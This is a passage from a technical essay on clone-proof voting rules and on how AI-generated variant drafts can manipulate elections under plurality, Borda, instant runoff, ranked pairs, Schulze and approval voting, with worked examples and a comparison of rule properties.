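Rules that resist clones can still be manipulated by adding other options. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) lists control by adding options as possible but NP-complete under Schulze and ranked pairs, which are both clone-proof. Free copies remove the computational difficulty of cloning under Copeland, but according to *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012), the Schulze problem stays NP-hard even when the manager may add as many options from the pool as they like.

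A short list of options weakens this protection. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) shows that the time needed to solve these problems grows steeply only with the number of options. If the pool contains ten drafts, there are 1,024 possible sets to add, and a computer can count the vote for each. A language model can write far too many drafts for a computer to check every set, but its operator can stop searching after finding one that works.

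### The number of variants

The price per clone in the model reflects how hard it is to find a suitable person. Elkind and colleagues concede that this may be very difficult in real elections. They say the model better fits software agents voting on a joint plan, since an agent can easily produce minor variations of a plan. Berker and colleagues say that the cost of a clone can be arbitrarily low when the options are AI outputs.

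When writing options takes almost no effort, the main limit on copying is probably the voters' attention. Few people would rank the 150 texts that the Copeland recipe puts on a ballot with ten original options. This gives a committee voting on drafts some protection from large-scale copying, but not from the one or two copies that are often enough to steer the vote under plurality and Borda.

Software voters don't tire in the same way. In *Habermolt* (2026), a system for group deliberation, an AI agent represents each participant. An agent can add a statement if it judges that an important position is missing, and every agent then ranks the whole pool. The system counts the rankings by the Schulze method, so adding exact clones should not change whether their group wins, but this protection doesn't cover statements that aren't clones, which agents can also add.

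### The choice of what to copy

In the model, the manager sees every voter's ranking before choosing what to copy. This is a strong assumption, but the choice can matter more than making many copies. In a Borda election given by Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank the options a, c, b, d and one ranks them d, c, b, a. Option a wins with 9 points and c is second with 8.

Suppose the manager wants c to win. Adding two copies of b gives c two more points from each of the four voters. Option a gains two points from only three of them, so c wins by 16 to 15. The order of the copies doesn't matter, because every voter ranks all of them below c. If the manager copies c instead and voters order the clones at random, k extra copies give each clone an expected 8 + 2k points, while option a has 9 + 3k, so each added copy of c puts the clones further behind a in expected points.

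In other Borda elections, copying only the preferred option can work however voters order the copies, but the conditions are strict. With an even number of voters, the preferred option must beat every higher-scoring rival head to head. There must also be enough copies for it to overtake those rivals, but not so many that it falls behind a lower-scoring option that beats it head to head.

A manager can duplicate more of the options when they are written text. A party can't normally make a rival party nominate a second candidate, but anyone who can read a rival's draft can submit a paraphrase of it. The generator still needs some information about how people will vote. Under plurality, a poll of first choices is enough to pick a target. The Borda example depends on which voters rank b between a and c, which such a poll doesn't show. No study cited here has tested how well a generator chooses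 a target with such partial information.

### The order of the copies

In the model, the manager has either no influence over how voters order the clones or, in the 0+ case, complete control. Elkind and colleagues use complete control mainly to find the limits of what copying can do. A writer who can adjust each variant has partial influence, more than someone who submits identical copies.

Maximin shows how much this could matter. Suppose 54 of 90 voters prefer plan a to plan b, so a wins. A generator replaces a with three versions, and the voters form three groups of 30 who order the versions as follows:

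| Voters | Best version | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| 30 | a2 | a3 | a1 |
| 30 | a3 | a1 | a2 |

Each version now loses to another by 60 votes to 30, so its maximin score is 30. Plan b still has 36 votes against every version, so it wins. If the 90 voters ranked the three versions at random, b would have less than a one in ten million chance of winning or tying.

The generator could try to create this cycle by dividing a small sum of money among the three groups. Each version would give two-thirds of the sum to one group and one-third to another, and a different group would get nothing each time. If the sum is too small to change anyone's mind about a and b, the versions remain clones. This example is constructed, and real voters may not follow their group's interest so closely, but it suggests that random ordering is a poor guide to the risk when someone writes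 the versions with particular voters in mind.

The cruder adjustments described earlier are enough under plurality and Borda, and veto needs none.

### Predictions of voters' rankings

According to Elkind and colleagues, cloning an option has an advantage over adding a new kind because the manager can predict where voters will rank the clone. A clone takes the original's place in every ranking, whereas the manager would have to pay for surveys to find out where voters would rank an unfamiliar option.

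Models that predict individual preferences could reduce this advantage. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that drafts statements for groups that disagree, already contains such a model. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how the system generates many candidate statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. In experiments with 5,734 participants, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

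The system uses these predictions to look for common ground. A generator could use the same technique to look for decoys, by writing many sets of variants, simulating the vote with each and submitting the set that most helps its preferred option. None of the studies cited here tests this, so any estimate of the size of the effect is an inference. The effect would depend heavily on how often the predictions are wrong.

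Suppose one set in 200 would really change the result, and the generator screens 1,000 sets. About five of them would work. If the simulation approves 80% of the sets that work and 5% of those that don't, it approves about four good sets and 50 bad ones. A set picked at random from these has a 7% chance of success, about 15 times better than one picked without the simulation. For an even chance, the simulation must approve no more than about 0.4% of the bad sets.

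If the predicted rankings are used as the ballots, as in a simulated election, prediction errors no longer protect the vote. Anyone who can query the predictor and enter statements can run the count in advance and know the result, as long as the other entries don't change.

### Copies that nobody intended

*On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, by Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, gives an example in which copies appear without a manipulator. A robot has to cross a shallow stream. It can put on rain boots and wade, or walk some distance to a bridge. The voters are algorithms that rank the plans by criteria such as time or the risk of getting wet. A planner may list the wading plan twice, once with the left boot going on first and once with the right.

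This duplicate can make either side lose, just as a deliberate copy can. If most algorithms rank both boot plans above the bridge but split evenly over which boot goes first, the bridge can win under plurality. If most rank the bridge first, but every algorithm ranks the left-boot plan above the right-boot plan because it came first in the list, the left-boot plan can win under Borda. Longer plans make the problem worse, since five preparations that can happen in any order produce 120 versions of one plan.

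Freeman and colleagues are less worried about clones in elections for political office, where there may be no well-known, charismatic person willing to copy another candidate's platform. They are more concerned about votes on plans, and about online votes where it is easy to create another identity.

A language model can cause a similar problem if it produces more of one kind of answer than another. Suppose someone asks a model for 20 drafts and gets 14 of kind A and 6 of kind B, and every voter ranks all the drafts of one kind above all those of the other. If 60% of voters prefer kind A and each group splits its votes evenly among its preferred drafts, plurality gives each A draft 4.3% of the vote and each B draft 6.7%. A draft of the less popular kind wins because its supporters' votes are split among fewer drafts.

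If each kind's supporters split their votes evenly among its drafts, kind A wins under plurality only if its share of the voters exceeds its share of the drafts, here 70%. Under Borda, if all voters agree on the order of the drafts within each kind, A wins whenever its share of the voters exceeds B's share of the drafts, here 30%. If voters order the drafts within each kind at random, the number of drafts of each kind has little effect under Borda, and the kind with majority support can be expected to win.

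Uneven sampling differs from deliberate cloning because it doesn't depend on the votes. The model would produce roughly the same mixture for a different electorate, and the mixture might hurt the kind of answer the model produces most often. A deliberate generator chooses copies for their effect on a particular vote. The two can combine, for instance if an organiser knows which answers a model tends to produce and picks the prompt or voting rule accordingly.

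The same concern arises in training. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts Tideman's requirement to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to adjust its behaviour. How often uneven sampling changes the winner of a vote is still an open empirical question.

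## Voting rules whose winner does not depend on copies

An organiser can choose a voting rule under which adding copies of an option doesn't affect whether that option or one of its copies wins, instead of trying to keep copies off the ballot. The best-known such rule is instant runoff, also called the alternative vote. Researchers often call it the single transferable vote (STV), a name that also covers a wider method for filling several seats. According to Berker and colleagues, Australia has used instant runoff for its House of Representatives since the early twentieth century.

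### Instant runoff

Each voter ranks the options. An option with more than half of the first places wins. If no option has that many, the option with the fewest first places drops out, and each of its ballots goes to the next remaining option on that ballot. This repeats until one option has a majority.

In the four-option profile of a1, a2, b and c, plurality elected b because a1 and a2 split their supporters. Under instant runoff, a2 drops out first with 2 ballots, and both pass to a1, which then has 5. Next c drops out with 3, and its ballots also pass to a1, which beats b 8 to 4. Without a2, a1 starts with 5 and the rest of the count is the same.

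Tideman gives the general argument. When a clone drops out, its ballots pass to any remaining clones, because no voter ranks an outside option between them. Once only one clone is left, it has exactly the ballots it would have had if the others had never stood. The copies also cannot make an outside option drop out too early. If an outside option has fewer ballots than each of several clones, it also has fewer than all of them together, so it would have dropped out at that point anyway.

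The same argument applies to uneven sampling. In the earlier example with 20 drafts, 60% of voters prefer kind A. Instant runoff elects an A draft because these voters' ballots stay with A drafts until one draft has a majority.

However, instant runoff has two serious faults, which both appear in this profile of 100 voters:

| Voters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | a | c | b |
| 33 | b | c | a |
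| 29 | c | a | b |

Option c is the Condorcet winner, since it beats a by 62 to 38 and b by 67 to 33. But it has the fewest first-place votes, so instant runoff eliminates it and a wins. Instant runoff therefore lacks Condorcet consistency, the property of always electing a Condorcet winner when there is one.

Suppose that five of the 33 voters in the middle row move a from last place to first. Option b then has only 28 first places and drops out instead of c. Its ballots pass to c, which beats a by 57 to 43. Option a loses because five more voters put it first. Instant runoff is therefore not monotone, since a rule is monotone if moving a winning option up on a ballot, with no other change, never makes it lose.

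A hybrid called Alternative-Smith fixes only the first fault. Before each elimination, it removes every option outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside the group. A Condorcet winner is the whole Smith set, so it wins at once. Berker and colleagues list the hybrid as independent of clones. But suppose 39 voters rank the options a, b, c, another 35 rank them b, c, a, and 26 rank them c, a, b. The majorities form a cycle, so all three options are in the Smith set. Option c drops out and a beats b. If ten of the 35 voters move a to the top, a loses, because b drops out instead and c beats a by 51 to 49.

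Tideman considered two such combinations. One uses instant runoff only when there is no Condorcet winner. The other searches the ballots for clone sets, keeps one member of each, and then applies any voting rule. Both would give independence of clones, but he objected that the method of choosing changes abruptly when a small change in the ballots makes them pass or fail the initial test. For example, if a single voter ranks another option between two copies, the search no longer identifies them as clones.

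### Scoring rules, with and without eliminations

Plurality, Borda and veto are scoring rules, which award each option points for its position on each ballot. Freeman and colleagues proved in 2014 that no scoring rule avoids both vote splitting and teaming, except the trivial one that gives every position the same points.

Their proof starts from the fact that a copy pushes down every option ranked below it. Suppose that two neighbouring positions in the middle of the ballot are worth different amounts. One voter ranks option c in the upper of these positions and option d last, and a second voter swaps the two, so c and d have equal scores. Now copy an option that the first voter ranks above c and the second voter ranks below d. c moves down a place on the first ballot while d keeps its place on the second, so their scores now differ. Freeman and colleagues add further ballots that put c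 and d far ahead of every other option, so the copy turns a tie for first place into a win for one of them.

A clone-proof scoring rule would therefore have to give the same points for every position except the first and the last. But copies can divide those positions too. If each option has the same number of first and last places, all of them tie. Copy one of them and let voters split evenly over the two versions, and each version has only half as many first and last places as the other options. Its score is then different from theirs, so the tie is broken. (When the values of first and last place cancel out exactly, the proof uses another profile.)

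This result does not apply to instant runoff, which recounts first places after each elimination. Any scoring rule can be applied in rounds like this, dropping the option with the lowest score each time. Coombs' rule does this with veto, so it drops the option with the most last places in each round. Baldwin's rule uses Borda scores and, unlike instant runoff, always elects a Condorcet winner.

Neither is independent of clones. In Tideman's 48-voter profile above, Coombs' rule elects y when all five options are on the ballot. If z, the clone of y, is removed, y is the first to drop out and v wins. Freeman and colleagues give a smaller example for Baldwin's rule. Two voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a and one ranks c, a, b. The Borda scores are 5, 4 and 3, so c drops out and a beats b by 3 to 1. Now add a copy of a:

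- one voter ranks a, a′, b, c
- one ranks a′, a, b, c
- one ranks b, c, a, a′
- one ranks c, a, a′, b

Options b and c now tie for the lowest score. If b drops out first, a′ drops out next, and c ties with a at two votes each. Adding a copy of a can therefore let c win a vote in which it previously came last.

Freeman and colleagues prove that instant runoff is the only rule of this kind that is independent of clones and meets a mild condition: if all voters submit the same ranking, that ranking must be among the rule's results. The condition excludes some odd rules that resist copies but reward last places, such as one that always drops the option with the fewest last places. The theorem applies to rules that return a full ranking of the options. Whether it also holds for rules that return only a winner is an open question. The theorem also doesn't cover more elaborate ways of eliminating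 options. For example, Freeman and colleagues describe a "nested" version, also independent of clones, that runs a whole instant runoff on the reversed ballots to decide which option to drop each time.

Changing the points cannot make a runoff scoring rule monotone either, as J. H. Smith proved earlier.

### How a cycle among clones defeats minimax

Rules based on majority margins seem a natural alternative, since a copy adds only its results against the other members of its clone set. The difficulty is keeping those results from affecting the contest with outside options.

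Minimax, which elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest, is almost independent of clones. With complete rankings, it is the same as the maximin rule described earlier. Tideman shows that it resists clones that come in pairs. At least one of any two clones beats or ties the other, so its worst defeat is the same as if the other were absent. The worst defeats of the options outside the pair don't change either.

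With three clones this argument fails, because each can lose to another. Tideman's Example 4 has 27 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | w, x, y, z |
| 5 | x, y, w, z |
| 4 | y, w, x, z |
| 5 | z, w, x, y |
| 4 | z, x, y, w |
| 3 | z, y, w, x |

Here w, x and y are clones, and each of them beats z by 3 votes. Among the clones, w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13 and y beats w by 5. The worst defeats are 5 for w, 9 for x, 13 for y and 3 for z. Minimax elects z, although z loses to every other option and 15 of the 27 voters rank it last. Without w on the ballot, x beats both other options and wins.

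One way to prevent this is to exclude z before comparing defeats. Under GOCHA, a rule devised by the political theorist Thomas Schwartz, an option wins if it belongs to a group that no outside option beats and that contains no smaller group of the same kind. In Example 4 the winners are w, x and y. Adding or removing a clone doesn't change which groups lose to outsiders, so GOCHA is independent of clones. It is also monotone and elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. But GOCHA declares a tie among all the options in a majority cycle at the top, which is why Tideman called it only half a voting rule.

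Using minimax to choose among the GOCHA winners correctly elects w in Example 4, but this doesn't always work, because the clones may belong to a larger cycle that includes outside options. GOCHA then excludes none of the options, and the clones' defeats by one another still count against them.

Tideman thought that such cases would be extremely rare, and that most electorates might reasonably prefer minimax for its simplicity. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) partly supports him, citing random simulations by Wright in which minimax agreed with Schulze's own clone-proof rule almost 99% of the time. But random ballots are a poor guide to votes on options that someone has written to produce a cycle.

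### Ranked pairs

Tideman designed the ranked pairs rule to keep the advantages of majority comparison without this weakness. It builds a complete order of the options in four steps:

1. Compute the majority margin for every pair of options.
2. List the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and lock in each majority preference, but skip any that would form a cycle with those already locked in.
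4. Elect the option at the top of the resulting order.

His Example 5 shows how the rule deals with one cycle inside another. It also has 27 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 7 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 3 | z, y, v, w, x |
| 6 | y, z, w, x, v |
| 3 | w, x, v, z, y |
| 5 | z, x, v, w, y |
| 3 | y, x, v, w, z |

Every voter ranks v, w and x next to one another, so they are clones. They beat one another in a cycle by large margins. In a second cycle, each clone beats y, y beats z and z beats each clone, all by small margins. The table shows the count with all five options and again without v.

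| Margin | Majority preference | With v | Without v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | w over x | locked in | locked in |
| 9 | v over w | locked in | absent |
| 7 | x over v | skipped | absent |
| 5 | y over z | locked in | locked in |
| 3 | each clone over y | locked in | locked in |
| 1 | z over each clone | skipped | skipped |
| | Final order | v, w, x, y, z | w, x, y, z |

The rule skips x over v because v is already above w, and w above x. It skips z over the clones because they are already above y, and y above z. The winner is v when v is on the ballot and w when it isn't. Independence of clones allows this change because both are clones, and y and z lose either way. Minimax instead elects y when v is on the ballot and w when it isn't. Restricting it to GOCHA winners doesn't change this, because all five options are in that group.

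Ranked pairs never overrides a large majority to satisfy several smaller ones. Tideman believed that any clone-proof rule based on margins had to work roughly this way. A comparison with the Kemeny rule shows why. That rule scores each possible order of the options by adding the margins the order respects and subtracting those it violates, then picks the order with the highest total. In Tideman's 48-voter profile, v beats x by 18, x beats y by 16 and y beats v by 14. With only these three options, the Kemeny rule overrides the smallest margin, 14, and elects v.

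If w and z return to the ballot, v and y each have a clone. Four comparisons now have a margin of 14, for a total of 56, and two have a margin of 16, for a total of 32. The Kemeny rule gives up the two comparisons with the smaller total instead, and y wins. Copies gain weight when a rule adds margins together, but ranked pairs still considers a margin of 16 before any of the four margins of 14.

### Why clones stay together in the final order

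Tideman's proof that ranked pairs is independent of clones first shows that no outside option can rank between two clones. The proof assumes that no two options tie head to head, and that two margins are equal only if they compare clones of the same options.

Suppose the final order put some outside options between an upper clone c and a lower clone d. Let x be the one with the largest margin, in either direction, against the clones. If the clones beat x, moving d up to just below c reverses only the comparisons between d and the outside options in between. Of these, the comparison with the largest margin, d over x, now agrees with the majority. If x beats the clones, moving c down to just above d corrects x over c in the same way. In both cases, the new order satisfies a larger majority, and any majorities it newly violates are smaller. Ranked pairs would have chosen it over the original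 order, so the original cannot have been the result.

The clones therefore form a block. Comparisons among the clones determine only their order within the block, and comparisons with outside options determine the block's position. Every clone has the same margin against any given outside option, so removing one doesn't move the block as long as another remains. A clone still wins if one won before, and otherwise the same outside option wins.

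### Equal margins and the repair of 1989

Tideman's 1987 proof left out elections in which unrelated pairs have equal margins. This gap is minor in a vote with millions of ballots, but such ties are unavoidable in a small committee. If nine voters each rank all seven options, for example, the 21 pairs of options can only have margins of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

Under the original rule, an option wins if at least one way of ordering the tied pairs puts it first in the final ranking. Tideman suspected that this rule was independent of clones too, but couldn't prove it. *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) showed that it wasn't, with an example of nine voters and seven options (a, b, b′, c, d, e and f).

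Options b and b′ are clones, and every margin is either 1 or 3. The margins of 3 are as follows:

- a, b, b′ and c each beat d
- d beats e
- e beats b and b′
- b and b′ each beat f
- f beats a

Option a loses to f by 3 and to c by 1, so it can win only if the count skips both defeats. To skip the defeat by f, the count must already have placed a above f through a chain from a to d to e to one of the clones to f, which puts that clone below e. To skip the defeat by c, it must already have placed a above c through a clone that loses to a and beats c. Since c is above d, this clone must also be above d.

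Option a can win under some order of the tied pairs when both clones, b and b′, are on the ballot, because the count can put b above d and b′ below e. If b′ leaves, b would have to be both above d and below e, which is impossible, so a cannot win under any order of the tied pairs.

This could happen because the tie-breaking treated comparisons that involve b differently from those that involve b′. Zavist and Tideman fix this by using a single voter's ranking to settle every tie. If two options tie head to head, the one this voter prefers counts as the winner. The count sorts pairs with equal margins by where the voter ranks the preferred option in each pair, and sorts pairs that share that option by where the voter ranks the other one. Because this voter, like everyone else, ranks clones next to each other, the tie-breaking can't separate them either. Zavist and Tideman prove that ranked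 pairs with this tie-breaking is completely independent of clones.

Giving one particular voter this role is unfair to the others. Drawing the voter at random gives everyone the same chance and preserves the protection, because a copy doesn't change whether its side wins, whichever voter is drawn. Tideman had already suggested in 1987 that a randomly drawn voter should choose among tied winners. Suppose a, its clone a′ and b tie, and half the voters rank b first. An equal lottery among the three would give the clones a combined two-thirds chance of winning. If a random voter chooses, their combined chance is one half, the same as a would have alone against b.

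To avoid breaking ties at random, an organisation can run the count once with each voter as the tie-breaker and declare every option that wins at least once a joint winner. Berker and colleagues show that this version of ranked pairs treats voters equally, is independent of clones and is easy to compute. The original version, which tries every order of the tied pairs, is vulnerable to clones and NP-hard to compute. A body that adopts ranked pairs therefore needs to specify the tie-breaking procedure in its rules.

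### The Schulze method

Markus Schulze proposed another solution in 1997. Like ranked pairs, it uses only majority margins, but it compares options through paths. A path from a to b starts at a, passes through any number of other options and ends at b. The strength of each step is its majority margin, and a path is as strong as its weakest step. If the strongest path from a to b is stronger than the strongest path from b to a, a ranks above b. An option wins if no other option ranks above it. Schulze proves that these comparisons never form a cycle, so there is always at least one winner.

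In Example 5, the strongest paths are:

| From / to | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | – | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| w | 7 | – | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| x | 7 | 7 | – | 3 | 3 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

For instance, v loses to z by 1 in the direct comparison, but the path from v to z through y has margins of 3 and 5, so its strength is 3. The strongest path from z to v is the direct one, with a strength of 1, so v ranks above z. Option v also has stronger paths to w, x and y than they have to it, so it wins. If v leaves the ballot, w wins. Schulze elects the same options as ranked pairs here, although the two rules don't agree in every election.

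The table also shows why clones make no difference to outside options. The paths among v, w and x have strengths from 7 to 11, but every path from a clone to y or z has strength 3, and every path back has strength 1.

This holds in general. Suppose a path between two outside options passes through several clones. We can shorten it by going straight from the first clone to the outsider that follows the last clone. This step has the same margin as the step from the last clone, because clones have equal margins against each outsider. The shorter path therefore has no new weak step and is at least as strong. So a strongest path between outsiders never needs more than one clone, and that clone can be any member of the set.

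A path that starts or ends in the clone set can be shortened in the same way, so that it starts at the last clone on the path or ends at the first one. Any other clone can take that clone's place. All the clones therefore have equally strong paths to and from each outside option, however many clones there are. If no outside option ranks above them, one of the clones wins, because the comparisons among them can't form a cycle.

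Schulze elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Every path to such an option ends with a comparison that it wins, so the last step has a negative margin, while its direct paths to the other options all have positive margins. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) also shows that no other option wins under Schulze when there is a Condorcet winner. Schulze is also monotone. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) names ranked pairs as the only other well-established rule with similar properties. Split Cycle and River are newer rules that use the same margins.

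Copies don't make the Schulze count hard to compute. The number of steps needed to find the strongest paths grows with the cube of the number of options, so a computer can easily handle a ballot with hundreds of texts. If voters may leave options unranked or tied, the organizers need to choose in advance how to measure a majority. Schulze allows several measures, such as the margin or the number of votes on the winning side. These give the same result when every ballot is a complete ranking, but can differ when some are not.

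The method has spread mainly among private organisations. The software project Debian adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and the Wikimedia Foundation has used it to elect its board. The Spanish town of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016. By Schulze's own count in October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over four million members use it. Ordinary associations can therefore run such a count, though their members may not understand why it resists copies.

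### Approval and rating ballots

Approval voting lets each voter approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. With a rating ballot, each voter scores every option, for example from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Under either rule, voters don't have to choose between two versions of the same thing, so copies need not split the vote.

Tideman agrees about "perfect clones", meaning options that every voter would rank as tied. Anyone who approves one of them can be expected to approve them all, so each gets the same total however many there are. Copies can then affect the result only when there is a tie. If a lottery gives all tied options an equal chance, extra copies make it more likely that one of them wins, but letting a randomly drawn voter choose again avoids this.

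A rating ballot offers broader protection if each voter's score for an option depends only on that option. Adding a new option, whether or not it is a copy, then leaves all existing totals unchanged, and the new option can win only by outscoring all the others. The same is true of approval voting if voters judge each option separately.

But which candidates a voter approves may depend on who else is running. If all 36 pupils in Tideman's school election had approved only their favourite, Tideman would still have won with 13 votes, because Michelle and Charlotte would have split theirs as they did under plurality. Approval voting is therefore not independent of clones in general, even though it handles perfect clones well.

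Scores can shift in a similar way. Suppose 60 voters prefer b to a and 40 prefer a to b, and each voter gives 10 points to their favorite option on the ballot and 0 to their least favorite. Option b wins by 600 points to 400. A generator then enters a′, a version of a with an extra clause. The 40 voters who prefer a to b dislike the clause mildly, but the other 60 detest it.

| Voters | Score for a | Score for a′ | Score for b |
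|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who prefer a | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 who prefer b | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 880 | 200 | 600 |

Every voter ranks a and a′ next to each other, so they are clones. But b's 60 supporters now give the lowest score, 0, to a′ and raise a from 0 to 8 points. Option a wins, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. An average of just over 3⅓ points from those 60 voters would have been enough for a to win.

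Approval voting is vulnerable to the same decoy. With only a and b on the ballot, b's supporters have no reason to approve a. Once a′ is added, some of them may also approve a to keep a′ from winning. If more than 20 of b's 60 supporters do this, a overtakes b.

An organiser can reduce this risk by asking voters to score each option before they see the others, and by tying the scores to fixed descriptions instead of to the best and worst entries. The organiser can't tell from the ballots whether voters kept to a fixed scale, whereas the protection that ranked pairs and Schulze give against exact clones comes from how they count complete rankings.

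### The price of each rule

A rule can resist copies even if voters don't understand why, but the options' supporters need to trust that it does. Otherwise, a candidate may withdraw unnecessarily for fear of splitting the vote. Berker and colleagues suggest that instant runoff and ranked pairs have an advantage here, because both can eliminate options one at a time in a way that shows copies don't affect who wins.

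Under ranked pairs, an option is eliminated as soon as the count locks in a majority preference against it. In Example 5, w over x eliminates x, v over w eliminates w, y over z eliminates z, and v over y eliminates y. If w and x had not stood, the count would still have eliminated z and then y. An observer can therefore find the elimination order without the extra clones by crossing them off the list, without rerunning the election.

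Berker and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test and prove that Schulze fails it, since the method has no natural sequence of rounds. The test models an observer who can follow each step but can't work ahead. It doesn't measure what real voters find convincing, and they may well find a long list of pairwise margins no easier to follow than a table of paths.

The table compares the rules on the properties discussed above. "Settles cycles" means that a majority cycle doesn't automatically produce a tie, although any rule can tie when votes are exactly balanced. The last column is partly a matter of judgement.

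| Rule | Protection against exact clones | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Monotone | Settles cycles | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | full | no | no | yes | easy, with visible rounds |
| Alternative-Smith | full | yes | no | yes | harder, since it combines two methods |
| GOCHA | full | yes | yes | no | hard, since it compares groups of options |
| Minimax | pairs only | yes | yes | yes | fairly easy |
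| Ranked pairs | full, with the 1989 tie-breaking | yes | yes | yes | moderate, with visible eliminations |
| Schulze | full | yes | yes | yes | hard, since it compares indirect paths |
| Approval and ratings | only if voters judge each option separately | no | yes | yes | very easy |

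## Which of several copies wins

Independence of clones determines whether a group of copies wins, but not which copy wins. The choice among copies hardly matters if they differ only in trivial ways, but it matters a great deal if a generator entered a variant because of the one detail that sets it apart.

In the four-option profile of a1, a2, b and c, suppose a2 is a draft charter and a1 is the same text plus a clause that gives a1's author control of the budget. With only a2, b and c on the ballot, instant runoff elects a2, which beats b by 8 to 4 in the last round. The author then enters a1, and a1 wins by the same margin, although nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1. This doesn't violate independence of clones, because one of the two drafts wins either way.

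The count eliminates a2 first because only two voters rank it first. Nine voters prefer a2 to a1, but seven of them rank b or c first, and a2 is eliminated before their ballots can transfer to it. The three voters who prefer a1 to a2 all rank a1 first, so it stays in the count.

### Composition consistency

A stronger requirement, composition consistency, also covers the choice inside a clone set. A rule must first choose the best clone sets and then use the same method to choose the best options inside them. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced it in 1996, apparently without knowing Tideman's work, according to Berker and colleagues.

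A clone decomposition divides all the options on the ballot into non-overlapping groups, each either a clone set or a single option. No voter ranks an outside option between two members of a group, so each ballot also ranks the groups. The list of these group rankings is the summary profile. If a1 and a2 form group A, and b and c stand alone, five voters rank the groups A, b, c; four rank them b, c, A; and three rank them c, A, b.

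Let f be the rule, P the full profile, S the summary profile, and P(K) the profile with only the options in group K. The rule is composition-consistent if, for every profile and every decomposition,

f(P) = the union of f(P(K)) over all groups K in f(S).

Instant runoff elects A from the summary profile, and it elects a2 by 9 to 3 when the vote is only among the copies in A. Composition consistency therefore requires a2 to win, but instant runoff elects a1 from the full ballot.

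Any composition-consistent rule that treats all options alike is also independent of clones. Removing one clone changes only the contents of one group in the summary profile, so the same groups still win.

An organisation with such a rule can put every draft on one ballot, or vote first on families of drafts and then on the versions in the winning family. The result is the same as long as the families are clone sets and all voters vote in both rounds.

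However, composition consistency doesn't protect the choice inside a family from further versions. Suppose a1, b and c in the twelve-voter profile were versions of a single text. With only a1 and c on the ballot, c wins by 7 to 5. If a generator adds b, ranked pairs elects a1, because it locks in b over c and a1 over b and then has to skip c over a1. Composition consistency allows this because no two of the three versions are clones.

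### Which rules pass

Most of the clone-proof rules that Berker and colleagues examined fail the stronger requirement, though not equally badly.

| Rule | Composition-consistent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff, Alternative-Smith | no | can elect a clone that most voters rank below another |
| Schulze, Split Cycle | no | can declare a tie between clones although a majority prefers one |
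| GOCHA, Smith set | no | can include a clone that would lose inside its own set |
| Ranked pairs, with each voter in turn as tie-breaker | no | can leave out a tied clone |
| Ranked pairs, with one fixed voter as tie-breaker | yes | – |
| Uncovered set, in Gillies's version | yes | – |

The Schulze method fails in a profile of 15 voters. Six rank the options a1, a2, b, c and five rank them c, a2, a1, b. The other four rank b first and c second, and split evenly on whether a1 or a2 comes third. Eight voters prefer a1 to a2 and seven prefer a2 to a1, a margin of 1. But each clone beats b by 7, b beats c by 5, and c beats each clone by 3. The paths through b and c, from a1 to a2 and from a2 to a1, therefore both have strength 3. This exceeds the direct margin of 1, so the method declares a tie between a1 and a2.

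Under Schulze, paths through outside options can erase a majority preference between clones, but they can't reverse it. Clones have equal margins against every outside option, so these paths are equally strong in both directions. At worst, the tie-break decides which clone wins. Under instant runoff, by contrast, the less popular clone can win outright.

Ranked pairs with one fixed voter as tie-breaker avoids both problems. Its final order keeps clones next to each other. The rule skips a preference between two clones only if a chain of locked-in preferences already puts them in the opposite order. Every option in that chain ranks between the two clones in the final order, so it must be a clone too. Outside options therefore do not affect the order of the clones. On the four-option profile, the rule elects a2.

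Using one voter's ranking to break ties gives that voter a special role. Running the count once with each voter as tie-breaker treats everyone alike, but loses composition consistency. If one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, this version elects a and c jointly. Because a and b are clones and tie with each other, composition consistency requires b to win too. Drawing the tie-breaking voter at random fails the corresponding condition for lotteries, because b has no chance of winning in this example. These failures depend on exact ties, which are rare in a large electorate but common in a committee.

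The uncovered set removes an option x if some option y beats x and every option that beats y also beats x. Gillies's version passes the test and treats voters alike, but it picks a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. Another version, which handles head-to-head ties differently, isn't even independent of clones.

### Finding the clones first

Berker and colleagues also give a procedure that makes any neutral rule composition-consistent. It arranges the clone sets in a PQ-tree, a diagram with two kinds of branching point. At a P-node, no group of two or more branches forms a clone set unless it includes all of them. At a Q-node, every voter ranks the branches in one fixed order or its exact reverse, so any run of neighbouring branches is a clone set.

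To see how this works, add two shorter versions of the charter, d and e, to the four-option profile:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, d, e, b, c |
| 2 | e, d, a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1, d, e |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, d, e, b |

Plurality elects b with 4 first places, against 3 each for a1 and c and 2 for e. The procedure uses plurality too, but applies it to one branching point at a time:

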